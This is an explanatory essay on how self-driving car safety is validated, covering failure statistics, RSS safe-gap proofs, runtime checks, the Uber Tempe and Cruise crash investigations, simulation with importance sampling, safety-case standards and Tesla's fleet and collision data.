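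Suppose every failure in this situation kills the child, and engineers want such deaths to stay below a tenth of the overall death rate for human drivers. The car may then fail in at most one in about 920 cases. To show this with 95% confidence, it has to handle about 2,750 cases without a failure. That is close to the number used for learning, but these have to be new cases in which the current software drives and nobody steps in. Collecting them on ordinary roads would take 2.75 billion driverless miles.

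Engineers can shorten this by measuring separately how often a situation occurs and how often the car fails when it does. Multiplying the two rates gives the failures per mile. Supervised cars can record how often the situation occurs. Estimating that rate to within 20% takes 96 cases, or little more than three days of driving by a fleet of Tesla's size. To measure how often the car fails, engineers can stage the situation with a dummy on a test track, or in a simulator if the simulated children behave realistically enough.

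This works only for situations that someone has thought of or found in the recordings. A fault that appears in any other situation, or only when no driver is there to correct it, can go unnoticed until the car drives alone. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a limited deployment and expands it as safe driving justifies more confidence. Fewer people are then exposed to any undiscovered fault at the beginning, when the company knows least about the car.

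## Engineered safety checks and how they are tested

Test drives alone can't prove that a new version of the software is safe before its release, so engineers look for other evidence. The most ambitious kind is a mathematical proof that a car following certain rules will not cause a crash.

### A provably safe gap

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of such rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from five common-sense rules: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. They translate each into formulas that software can check.

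The first rule requires a safe following distance. Suppose the car in front, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at b_f, the hardest deceleration one can reasonably expect. The car behind, travelling at speed v_r, takes a time ρ to respond. In the worst case, it accelerates at a rate a during that time, then brakes at only b_r, the minimum the rule requires.

1. While responding, the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², and its speed rises to v_r + a·ρ.
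2. Braking to a stop from that speed takes a further (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r).
3. The front car travels v_f² / (2·b_f) before it stops.

The gap has to cover the difference:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

If the result is negative, any gap is large enough. Comparing the two stopping points is sufficient because the front car brakes harder. Once the cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

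For example, two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres while responding and reaches 31 m/s, then needs 120.125 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 15.25 + 120.125 − 56.25, or about 79 metres, which is 2.6 seconds of driving at 30 m/s.

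Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof follows the trip step by step, starting with a safe gap and showing that each time the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision. In traffic, the car has a separate acceleration limit for each of the other cars and obeys the strictest.

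The safe gap depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the rear car can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks from 79 metres to 19. If the car in front might stop instantly, the gap grows to 135 metres, too long for normal traffic. If engineers assume 8 m/s² but the front car brakes at 10, its stopping distance is 11 metres shorter than expected, and the rear car can hit it at 21 mph without breaking the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

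### What the proof takes for granted

The proof also assumes that the car has measured its surroundings correctly. Suppose the car ahead is doing 20 m/s but perception measures 30. The real safe gap is 110 metres, but the software allows 79. If the car ahead brakes hard, the self-driving car can hit it at 35 mph even though the software applied the formula correctly. If perception misses the car ahead, the software has no gap to check.

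Mobileye's answer is to build three sensing systems on different technologies and to treat a situation as dangerous when at least two of them detect danger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the combined error rate is then at most 6cp², where p is the error rate of a single system and c is how many times more often two systems fail together than they would if their failures were independent. If each system misses a danger at most once in 100,000 hours and reports a false one no more often than that, the limit with c = 1 is 0.6 errors in a billion hours, which meets their target of one. If bad weather raised c to 1,000, the limit would be 600, so this guarantee too depends on nearly independent failures.

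RSS also has a rule for hidden pedestrians. It lets a car assume that a child behind a parked vehicle will not come out faster than a set speed. In Santa Monica, whether 17 mph was acceptable would have depended on that assumed speed. A low value allows the car to pass at 17 mph and makes the child responsible for the crash, while a high value makes the car crawl past every parked vehicle. Somebody still has to choose the value, but the formula makes the choice explicit, so a regulator can dispute it.

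### Checks that run in the car

Aircraft had runtime checks long before cars did. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated controller and a second one, based on the simpler control laws of the older 747, that keeps the plane within the limits of that design. Engineers therefore have to verify only the simpler controller thoroughly.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this works less well for cars, where the hardest part is perception. A check has to be simple enough to verify, and it has to catch real dangers without braking for imaginary ones. They use snow to show how these demands conflict. A check that brakes only when at least 10% of the lidar points ahead are too close will miss a motorcycle that accounts for a smaller share, but a check with a lower threshold will brake for snowflakes. Software that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles would avoid both errors, but it would probably be too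 complicated to verify.

Their design, Certified Control, leaves the difficult work to the main software and makes it hand over evidence. The main software removes the snowflakes and picks out lidar points that show a clear lane. The lidar signs its readings digitally, so the main software can't invent any. The check then has to confirm only three things:

- every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance
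- the points reach the edges of the lane
- no gap between them is large enough to hide an obstacle above a certain size

If the main software mistakes a fallen branch for snow and deletes it, a hole appears among the points and the check rejects the plan.

This check took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepared the evidence. The researchers proved by hand that the 32 lines do what they should, and used an automated solver to confirm, for up to 100 points, that evidence which passes the check rules out such an obstacle. Proofs of this kind are feasible only for very small programs. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took 25 to 30 person-years.

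The team tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The check let the car drive through the confetti and stopped it for the cables. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the check would stop falsely or miss an obstacle on a real road. The check can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, because both leave the same gap in the evidence that the lane is clear. A bug in the main software could also stop the car on an empty motorway, which is itself dangerous. The check establishes only that the lane is clear now, so it would not respond to a child who is still behind an SUV.

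Certified Control also requires the main software to supply evidence for its plan. Jackson and colleagues doubt that a single network that turns sensor data into control commands can do this.

Waymo made a different compromise with its validation layer, which rejects proposed paths that break physical limits or traffic laws or that risk a collision. Because the layer is "AI-based", it is very unlikely to be simple enough to prove correct. Waymo has in effect given up a provable check for one that can handle city traffic. That seems a sensible trade, but such a check needs its own statistical evidence. Waymo's description includes no figures for how often the layer rejects a path or how often those rejections are correct.

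Hand-written rules can also help while a network is still learning. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (2021), researchers trained networks to follow another car in a simulator, with and without rules that stepped in when the gap became too small. A small network never learned to drive safely without the rules, but when trained with them it avoided every collision in up to ten hours of testing, although it once came within 0.79 seconds of the car ahead. A larger network did about equally well on average with or without the rules, though they kept its smallest gap wider. This fits the bitter lesson in that the built-in knowledge helped the smaller network most.

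### Tempe, March 2018

A badly designed rule can make a car more dangerous. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed how the software had classified the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
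| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

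The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers also had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators had sometimes met people doing this, but the company had not changed the design in response.

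Another rule took effect 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had added it because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second, the software delayed its response for one second. This gave it time to recheck the danger and the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her. If the crash had become unavoidable by then, the car would only slow gently and sound a warning. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

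A rough calculation suggests that full braking at 7 m/s², starting 1.2 seconds before the crash, would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph. The pause was a bad rule, but the software had already wasted more than four seconds by then. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond.

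The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking used separate sensors, but Uber had switched it off because the two radars might interfere with each other. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the situation on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it. These tests are some of the most direct evidence for a runtime check with its own sensors. Uber later changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run. It also made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, and phased out the one-second pause.

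### San Francisco, October 2023

In the Cruise crash, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had stopped in a crosswalk, and the impact sent her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pieced the sequence together from the outside investigators' findings. His *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the lidar had a poor view of the woman so close to the car, and that the software classified the frontal impact as a side impact. This mattered because, according to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, one subsystem made the car stay put or pull over after a collision, depending partly on where the impact had been. The software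 had also failed to register that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, so pulling over was unnecessary as well as harmful.

One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs the whole time. The car finally stopped when another engineered rule reacted to a spinning wheel. Without that rule, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

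The learned part of the software had done badly too. When the woman first walked across the robotaxi's lane, the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted she would be out of the way before the car arrived. Later, when she was thrown into the lane, braking at once would have avoided hitting her, but the car didn't issue a braking command until a quarter of a second before impact.

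The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so each part had apparently worked as its designers intended. The car was trying to pull over to the side of the road, a stop the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects to the name because the side of the road is not necessarily the safest place for a car. He argues that after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably just hit, the car should have waited for a person to approve any further movement. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving.

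In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, according to NHTSA (2023). California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise later published an outside law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators.

Uber's rule for avoiding needless braking and Cruise's rule for keeping damaged cars out of traffic both had reasonable aims, but they became dangerous because the cars misperceived the road. Engineers therefore have to test such rules with faulty perception as well as correct perception.

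### Making rare crashes common

A test programme could run for a very long time before a pedestrian landed in front of a car. Engineers can create dangerous situations on purpose in simulation, but filling a simulator with reckless drivers greatly overstates the crash rate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun et al., 2023) showed how to correct for this in complicated traffic.

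The correction is a standard statistical method called importance sampling. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in a million, and the car under test crashes in half of those cases. Its crash rate is one in two million trips. Engineers now make the cut-in happen on one trip in ten, which is 100,000 times too often, and count each resulting crash as only 1/100,000 of a crash. In 1,000 trips they see about 100 cut-ins and 50 crashes, which count as 0.0005 of a crash. Dividing by 1,000 trips gives one in two million again, after a tiny fraction of the driving. In general,

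crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ (crash on trip i) · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of trips, "crash on trip i" is 1 or 0, P(xᵢ) is the probability of what happened on that trip in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the altered traffic.

The difficulty is deciding which manoeuvres to make more common, because other drivers make thousands of small decisions on every trip. Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose them. Most traffic involves little danger, so they discarded more than 99% of the moments and trained the network on the rest. It learned when the most threatening car nearby should make a hostile move, while the other cars kept driving as people do in recordings.

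On a simulated two-lane highway, the software under test crashed about once in 6.3 million ordinary trips of 400 metres, and about once in 310 trips in the hostile traffic. After the hostile-traffic results were weighted, the two crash-rate estimates agreed. Measuring the rate to within 30% takes about 190 million ordinary trips, enough for about 30 crashes, but only about 91,000 hostile ones, roughly 2,100 times fewer. For trips of 25 km, the reduction was about 940-fold. A real car also drove among virtual cars on two test tracks. This evaluation needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each.

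These savings are relative to ordinary driving in the same simulator. Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased because its estimates match, on average, those from ordinary driving in that simulator, which may misrepresent real roads. They modelled other vehicles and road layout, but not weather. If a simulator has no children who run out from behind parked cars, P is zero for that event, and reweighting cannot account for it.

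Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that a simulator confirmed to predict the crash rate of one version of the software may not do so for the next. The new version might, once in a hundred million cases, do something odd that confuses human drivers, and nobody would have modelled their reaction. This is a strong argument against using a simulator alone to show that fatal errors are extremely rare, but a much weaker one against using it to find faults, because a crash in simulation is worth investigating even if nobody knows how often it would happen on the road.

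### When the checker is learned too

Feng described the method as "essentially AI against AI", according to Tsinghua University. Waymo also relies on learning for much of its validation. Besides the onboard layer, it uses a learned "critic" to look for bad driving in simulation and in the millions of miles its cars drive each week. Its simulator also uses learned models to make traffic react realistically to the car. A supporter of fleet data could fairly ask why learning isn't good enough for driving if it is good enough for judging it.

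One answer is that judging driving is often easier than driving. The critic has more time and can use what happened afterwards. An onboard check only has to recognise a bad path, whereas the driving model has to find a good one. Waymo says that without a good critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". But a critic that learned from the same examples could miss the same problems.

Tests can overstate how well a safety check works if the check shares blind spots with the driving model. Suppose the driving model proposes a dangerous path in one difficult situation out of 1,000, and tests show that the check catches 99% of dangerous paths. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets past the check in one situation out of 100,000. But if the check misses half of the dangerous paths that this particular model proposes, that rises to one in 2,000. The check would still score 99%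 on dangerous paths that engineers made up. Engineers therefore have to test it on the driving model's own mistakes, including new ones that neither program has trained on. Fleet data is useful for this because a large fleet collects such mistakes quickly.

The check should also have its own source of information about the road. If Uber had added a second learned program that read the same list of objects, that program would have received the same entry for a bicycle in the next lane. Volvo's emergency braking had its own sensors. Waymo describes its layer as independent without specifying which sensors, perception software or training data it shares with the driving model.

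Somebody outside the driving team also has to decide what counts as bad driving. A critic trained to rate whatever most people do as good might accept 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school. The critic's ratings also need to be compared regularly with evidence that no model produced, such as injuries, damage and the judgment of human reviewers. If a car crashes after a manoeuvre that the critic rated as good, the crash gives engineers information about the critic as well as the car. The critic can still be trained rather than written by hand, and the physics of braking can stay fixed throughout.

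### Putting the argument in writing

A safety case has to explain how all this evidence fits together and why it is enough. Three standards cover different parts of the job. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation, for example when low sun blinds a camera. Engineers following it search for the conditions that trigger such failures, including unknown ones. The Cruise crash belongs in this category. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists the subjects that the safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test.

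Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, has argued that companies should attach measurements to the claims in a safety case and keep checking them after release. If a claim turns out false, the safety case has a defect, whether or not anyone was hurt. For example, a company might claim that pulling over after a collision reduces risk. That depends on a second claim, that the software can tell whether somebody is under the car. If the company writes down the second claim, an assessor can challenge it and engineers can test it with a dummy.

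This is a good argument for the method, but it isn't evidence that safety cases prevent crashes. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases lack the scientific basis of statistical testing, though engineers widely accept them and Britain requires them for nuclear power plants. The company usually writes its own safety case and has an incentive to find the argument convincing. Uber's test programme isn't evidence either way, since the NTSB found that it didn't even have a corporate safety plan.

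Regulators have nevertheless chosen this approach. On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first international regulations for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a manufacturer to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor its cars and report problems after release. UN News (2026) adds that auditors must examine the company's safety management system and that simulators must meet strict credibility criteria.

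The rules don't set one crash rate that every car must beat, as the law firm Sidley points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This avoids the mileage problem but leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever assesses the safety case. The rules are mainly about evidence, so a single-network car could in principle qualify if its maker presents a convincing safety case. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

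One of the two UN texts is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the US can adopt, but it has no force in the US until NHTSA writes it into national rules. American carmakers have traditionally certified their own vehicles, and NHTSA has stepped in afterwards through investigations and recalls, as it did with Cruise. At the time of the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, developers didn't have to send NHTSA a safety self-assessment, and NHTSA did not approve the ones it received. States can be stricter, and California used its permit system to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

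## What Tesla's customer fleet collects and what it has delivered

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla could release its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) to customers as driver assistance and learn from what their cars encountered. By June 2026 it had shipped the software to 1.3 million cars, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026).

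### How a clip gets from a car into the training set

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described the process in a 2021 talk. Tesla wanted its cars to judge distance and speed from cameras alone, so that it could stop fitting radar. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) and Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* summarise the steps:

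1. Tesla installs a new network in customers' cars in "shadow mode", in which it makes predictions but doesn't control anything.
2. Small programs called triggers look for moments worth saving. There were 221 of them. One kind fired when the cameras and the radar disagreed, and another when the car entered or left a tunnel.
3. The car uploads a short clip of that moment.
4. Large networks on Tesla's servers label the objects in the clip, and people check and correct the labels.
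5. Engineers turn the network's mistakes into tests, add similar clips to the training set, retrain the network and start again.

Tesla went through this loop seven times. It ended up with a million ten-second clips containing six billion labelled objects.

Labelling is easier on a server than in the car because the software can use later parts of the recording. A car must estimate another vehicle's speed from the data it has collected so far, while the labelling software can also use the footage of where that vehicle went next. If a pedestrian disappears behind a parked car and comes out on the other side, the software can connect the two sightings and fill in the gap. Elluswamy explained this at a Tesla event that pharath transcribed in *Tesla AI day 2021*.

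He also described a case in which a truck dumped snow in front of a Tesla and the software lost track of the car ahead. Tesla searched its fleet for similar clips and labelled 10,000 of them within a week, which he said would have taken human labellers several months. The team did the same for about 200 conditions.

Tesla's cars now have more ways to find useful clips. In his 2025 talk, Elluswamy listed triggers, small networks that look for particular scenes, and a constant comparison of the driving network's predictions with what happened. The comparison doesn't require anyone to anticipate the situation. This partly addresses a problem Karpathy raised in 2021, when he said a person still had to "intuit" that something like a tunnel entrance would be difficult.

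But the comparison can miss bad habits that rarely have consequences. Suppose a driver passes a line of cars outside a school at 17 mph, as the network predicted, and no child runs out. The comparison would not trigger the car to save the clip, even if 17 mph was too fast.

### Why most miles stay in the car

Elluswamy says Tesla could never store all the data from the 500 years of driving its fleet does each day. The 2021 clips took up 1.5 petabytes, or about 150 megabytes for each second of driving. At that rate, one day of the fleet's driving would take up about 1,600 times as much storage as the 2021 clips.

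In the February 2026 version of his talk, Elluswamy said collecting everything and filtering it afterwards would also be a tremendous waste. The cars therefore look for less common scenes, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing the road.

The million clips from 2021 total about 2,800 hours of driving, which today's fleet does in under a minute. The triggers determine how many of the rare events the cars encounter over all that mileage reach Tesla. A company with a tenth of the cars could collect as many useful clips if it recognised ten times the share of these events. The ONE-Drive experiments showed how much such selection can reduce the data needed.

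Some events are too rare even for Tesla's fleet. In 2021, Elluswamy gave the example of a couple running along a highway with their dog among fast-moving cars, a scene Tesla had to create in a simulator.

### A thousand encounters

In 10 billion miles with FSD switched on, Tesla's cars would encounter an event that happens once in 10 million miles, such as a cyclist falling into the car's path, about 1,000 times. That is a good supply of training examples, and manual driving adds more. The rare scenes that Elluswamy showed in 2025 as examples of training data all came from manual driving.

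Far fewer of those clips show what the current software would do if nobody took over. If Tesla keeps a version in use for a month and the fleet drives 29 million miles a day, that version covers 870 million miles and encounters the falling cyclist about 87 times. If drivers take over in two thirds of those cases, the software handles the whole event in the other 29. Even 29 safe outcomes would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about one in ten. The 29 are probably also the easier cases, because drivers tend to take over when a situation looks dangerous.

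The two-thirds figure is invented. Even if no driver ever took over and the software handled all 87 cases, the result would rule out only failure rates above about one in 29.

Shadow mode can't fill this gap because it is an open-loop test. It can record that the silent network would have braked later than the driver, but not what would have happened if it had.

Tesla addresses this by replaying the event in its learned simulator. In one recording, a driver took over because the car was passing too close to a pedestrian walking a dog. Elluswamy showed newer software giving the pedestrian and dog more room in a generated copy of the scene. The copy was missing a stop sign, which he said was not the important detail. That is reasonable for this test, but a stop sign could matter most at another junction. Tesla could also run the old software in the simulator to find out whether it would have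 hit the pedestrian, although the answer would depend on how realistically the simulated pedestrian moved.

### Musk's mileage forecasts

In his 2016 *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk expected worldwide regulatory approval to take "something on the order of 6 billion miles". Tesla's cars were then adding just over 3 million miles a day, and at that rate they would have reached the target in early 2022. Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles* reports that Musk later repeated the estimate during the FSD beta programme.

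Cars using FSD had driven more than 6.4 billion miles by mid-November 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). FSD still lacked worldwide approval. It was on sale in countries including the US, China, Australia and South Korea, but drivers had to supervise it everywhere it was sold.

In January 2026, after Tesla had missed its goal of offering unsupervised driving by the end of 2025, Musk gave a new threshold of roughly 10 billion miles for safe unsupervised driving. Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026) reports that Tesla's safety page showed that total on May 4. Seven months later, customers still have to supervise their cars.

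Electrek reported 29 million miles a day in late April, and Tesla's published totals make that plausible. The total was 8.2 billion miles in February, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. To reach 10 billion by May 4, the fleet must have averaged between 20 and 28 million miles a day, depending on the date of the February total. Electrek's figure for the start of the year, 14 million a day, looks too low, because the totals from mid-November to February imply between 17 and 23 million.

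In October Tesla set the second quarter of 2027 as its target for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, Electrek, 2026) explains that owners would add their cars to the robotaxi fleet Tesla manages, and the cars would drive themselves only where that service already runs. Musk went much further in December, when he told shareholders he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year", according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026). He has been badly wrong before, having once promised a million robotaxis for 2020 (Fortune, 2025).

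Both mileage thresholds failed as predictions of timing. They could still be correct as minimum amounts of data, but then we would learn little from reaching them, because some other requirement may be unmet.

### How safe supervised driving is

Tesla advertises "7x fewer major and minor collisions" on its page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, where it also says that the feature does not make the car autonomous. Such claims are based on 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the US and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one per 660,000 miles, according to Sina Auto, so cars using FSD appear to go eight times as far between major collisions.

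The two numbers count different things. For its own cars, Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. For the American average, Tesla's notes on method say that it counts every vehicle in any crash where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. If one car is towed and the other has only a dented bumper, both count against human drivers, but a Tesla with only a dented bumper would not count against FSD. Tesla acknowledges limitations in its estimate, some of which could make the American average look too low, since people don't report every crash to the police.

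Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is fairer, because the same equipment records both groups. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission for approval in Europe, gives major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025. The figures for manual driving are for cars with modern safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD | Manual | Manual rate divided by FSD rate |
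|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 1.8 |
| Major through roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 3.2 |
| Busier town streets | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 2.0 |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 1.7 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 2.5 |

People driving these Teslas manually went about 2 million miles between major collisions, three times as far as Tesla's estimate for the average American driver. Much of the eightfold difference must therefore come from the cars, their owners or the mismatched definitions rather than from FSD.

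Part of the remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the choice of roads. Highways have the fewest collisions per mile, and people use FSD there more often. If the manual miles had the same mix of roads as the FSD miles, their collision rate would be about 0.39 per million, which would reduce the factor to 2.0.

Drivers also choose when to use FSD on a given type of road. Suppose the hardest tenth of the miles causes half the collisions, and drivers always switch FSD off for those miles. Since FSD accounted for about 7% of the miles in Tesla's data, manual driving would then show nearly twice FSD's collision rate even if FSD were no safer. This case is extreme because real drivers don't avoid every difficult stretch, but it shows that drivers' choices alone could produce a difference as large as the one Tesla found. Tesla says it could not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and that its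 results are associations, not causal estimates. The FSD figures also come only from cars with Tesla's newer onboard computer, while the manual group includes older cars.

Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has studied Tesla's Autopilot, told The Verge that he puts "very little faith in these numbers" because of what he called the company's past deceptions. The European submission deserves somewhat more trust than the advertising. Tesla says it spent several months checking the data with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, and it published the number of collisions and miles for each type of road. Even accurate counts don't correct for drivers' choices.

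Tesla's definitions also leave out most collisions with pedestrians. A minor collision requires the car's speed to change by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits an 80 kg adult at 30 mph loses only about 2 km/h from the impact, so a fatal crash could go uncounted unless a restraint deploys. The Santa Monica crash would probably not have counted either. The omission affects FSD and manual driving alike, but it means the table provides very little evidence about whether FSD protects pedestrians.

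The change over time is more encouraging for Tesla. On busier town streets, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for manual driving hardly changed. On highways, FSD's rate rose by 17% as its mileage quadrupled, but the 2024 data include only 29 highway collisions, so the true change could be anything from a 21% fall to a 75% rise. The fall in town fits the claim that more data and newer software make the car safer, although the drivers and the places where they used FSD may also have changed.

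Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before it, while the US regulator NHTSA requires a report if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the crash and somebody was hurt or a vehicle needed towing. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 such reports from Tesla for July 2026, up from 135 in March. Four of the crashes were fatal. The increase doesn't show that the software became more dangerous, because the fleet's mileage was also growing quickly. The reports cover both FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's older system, so dividing their number by FSD's mileage wouldn't give a meaningful rate.

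In one fatal crash in Maryland, a Tesla turned left across the path of a motorcycle, and three people died. Tesla reported that driver assistance was on but withheld its description of what happened, so the public can't tell whether the software or the driver decided to turn. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026), Lambert found that Tesla withholds this description in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. If Tesla published the descriptions, outsiders could start to separate the software's mistakes from the drivers'.

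In its European submission, Tesla credits the low collision rates partly to drivers taking over and to the camera that monitors their attention. Tesla also says that judging FSD only by how well it performs manoeuvres would be a "fundamental mischaracterization". In European tests, the software passed 98.9% of nearly 7,000 roundabout trials, with no safety-critical events. Failing about one roundabout in 90 may be acceptable when a driver is ready to correct the car, but a driverless car would have to handle those failures itself.

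### A driverless service, but a small one

Tesla's data helped produce a driverless service that uses only cameras, which shows that software developed on supervised miles can drive without a person. Tesla removed the safety monitors from some of its Austin robotaxis in early 2026, and by June it was also running driverless cars in Houston and Dallas. Elluswamy showed one of them swerving around cyclists who suddenly fell into its path. He also said that when Tesla first released FSD in China, the system could drive there under supervision even though Tesla had no Chinese data.

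However, the service is tiny compared with the data behind it. By October it ran in six metropolitan areas and had covered nearly 2 million unsupervised miles, less than one for every 5,000 supervised miles. So the 10 million miles that Kothari reported in December probably include many supervised ones. Lambert describes mostly small zones, low-speed routes and little highway driving. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had 34 cars for the whole Houston zone. Waymo has driven about a hundred times as many driverless miles without a customer fleet.

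Waymo would see this as support for its "false summit" argument that human supervision can hide new situations until the car drives alone. The delay fits that explanation, but it also fits others. Tesla may need longer because it doesn't use lidar. Running empty cars also requires people to clean them and rescue them when they get stuck. Musk told shareholders in December that it would be dangerous to give everyone the ability to recover stuck cars remotely, and that Tesla had to be careful about expanding.

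Tesla's plan supports a weaker version of Waymo's argument. Tesla intends to release unsupervised FSD first where its own driverless cars already operate. If 10 billion supervised miles were enough to show that the software could drive alone, Tesla could release it wherever FSD already works and the law allows.

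## Crash records of driverless services

Driverless cars have no human driver whose interventions could hide the software's mistakes. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, and Tesla's had driven nearly 2 million by the end of September.

### How to compare a robotaxi with a person

Robotaxi companies report minor collisions that people often tell nobody about. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 60% of human crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Waymo describes on its safety data page how its researchers allow for this:

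1. They count crashes in which somebody reports an injury, an airbag inflates, or somebody is seriously hurt or dies, no matter who caused the crash.
2. They take human crash rates from police records for the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.
3. They raise the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the missing 32%, so 68 crashes in the police records count as 100.
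4. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes.

In 2022, the 5.9 million crashes in American police records involved 10.5 million vehicles. That comes to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

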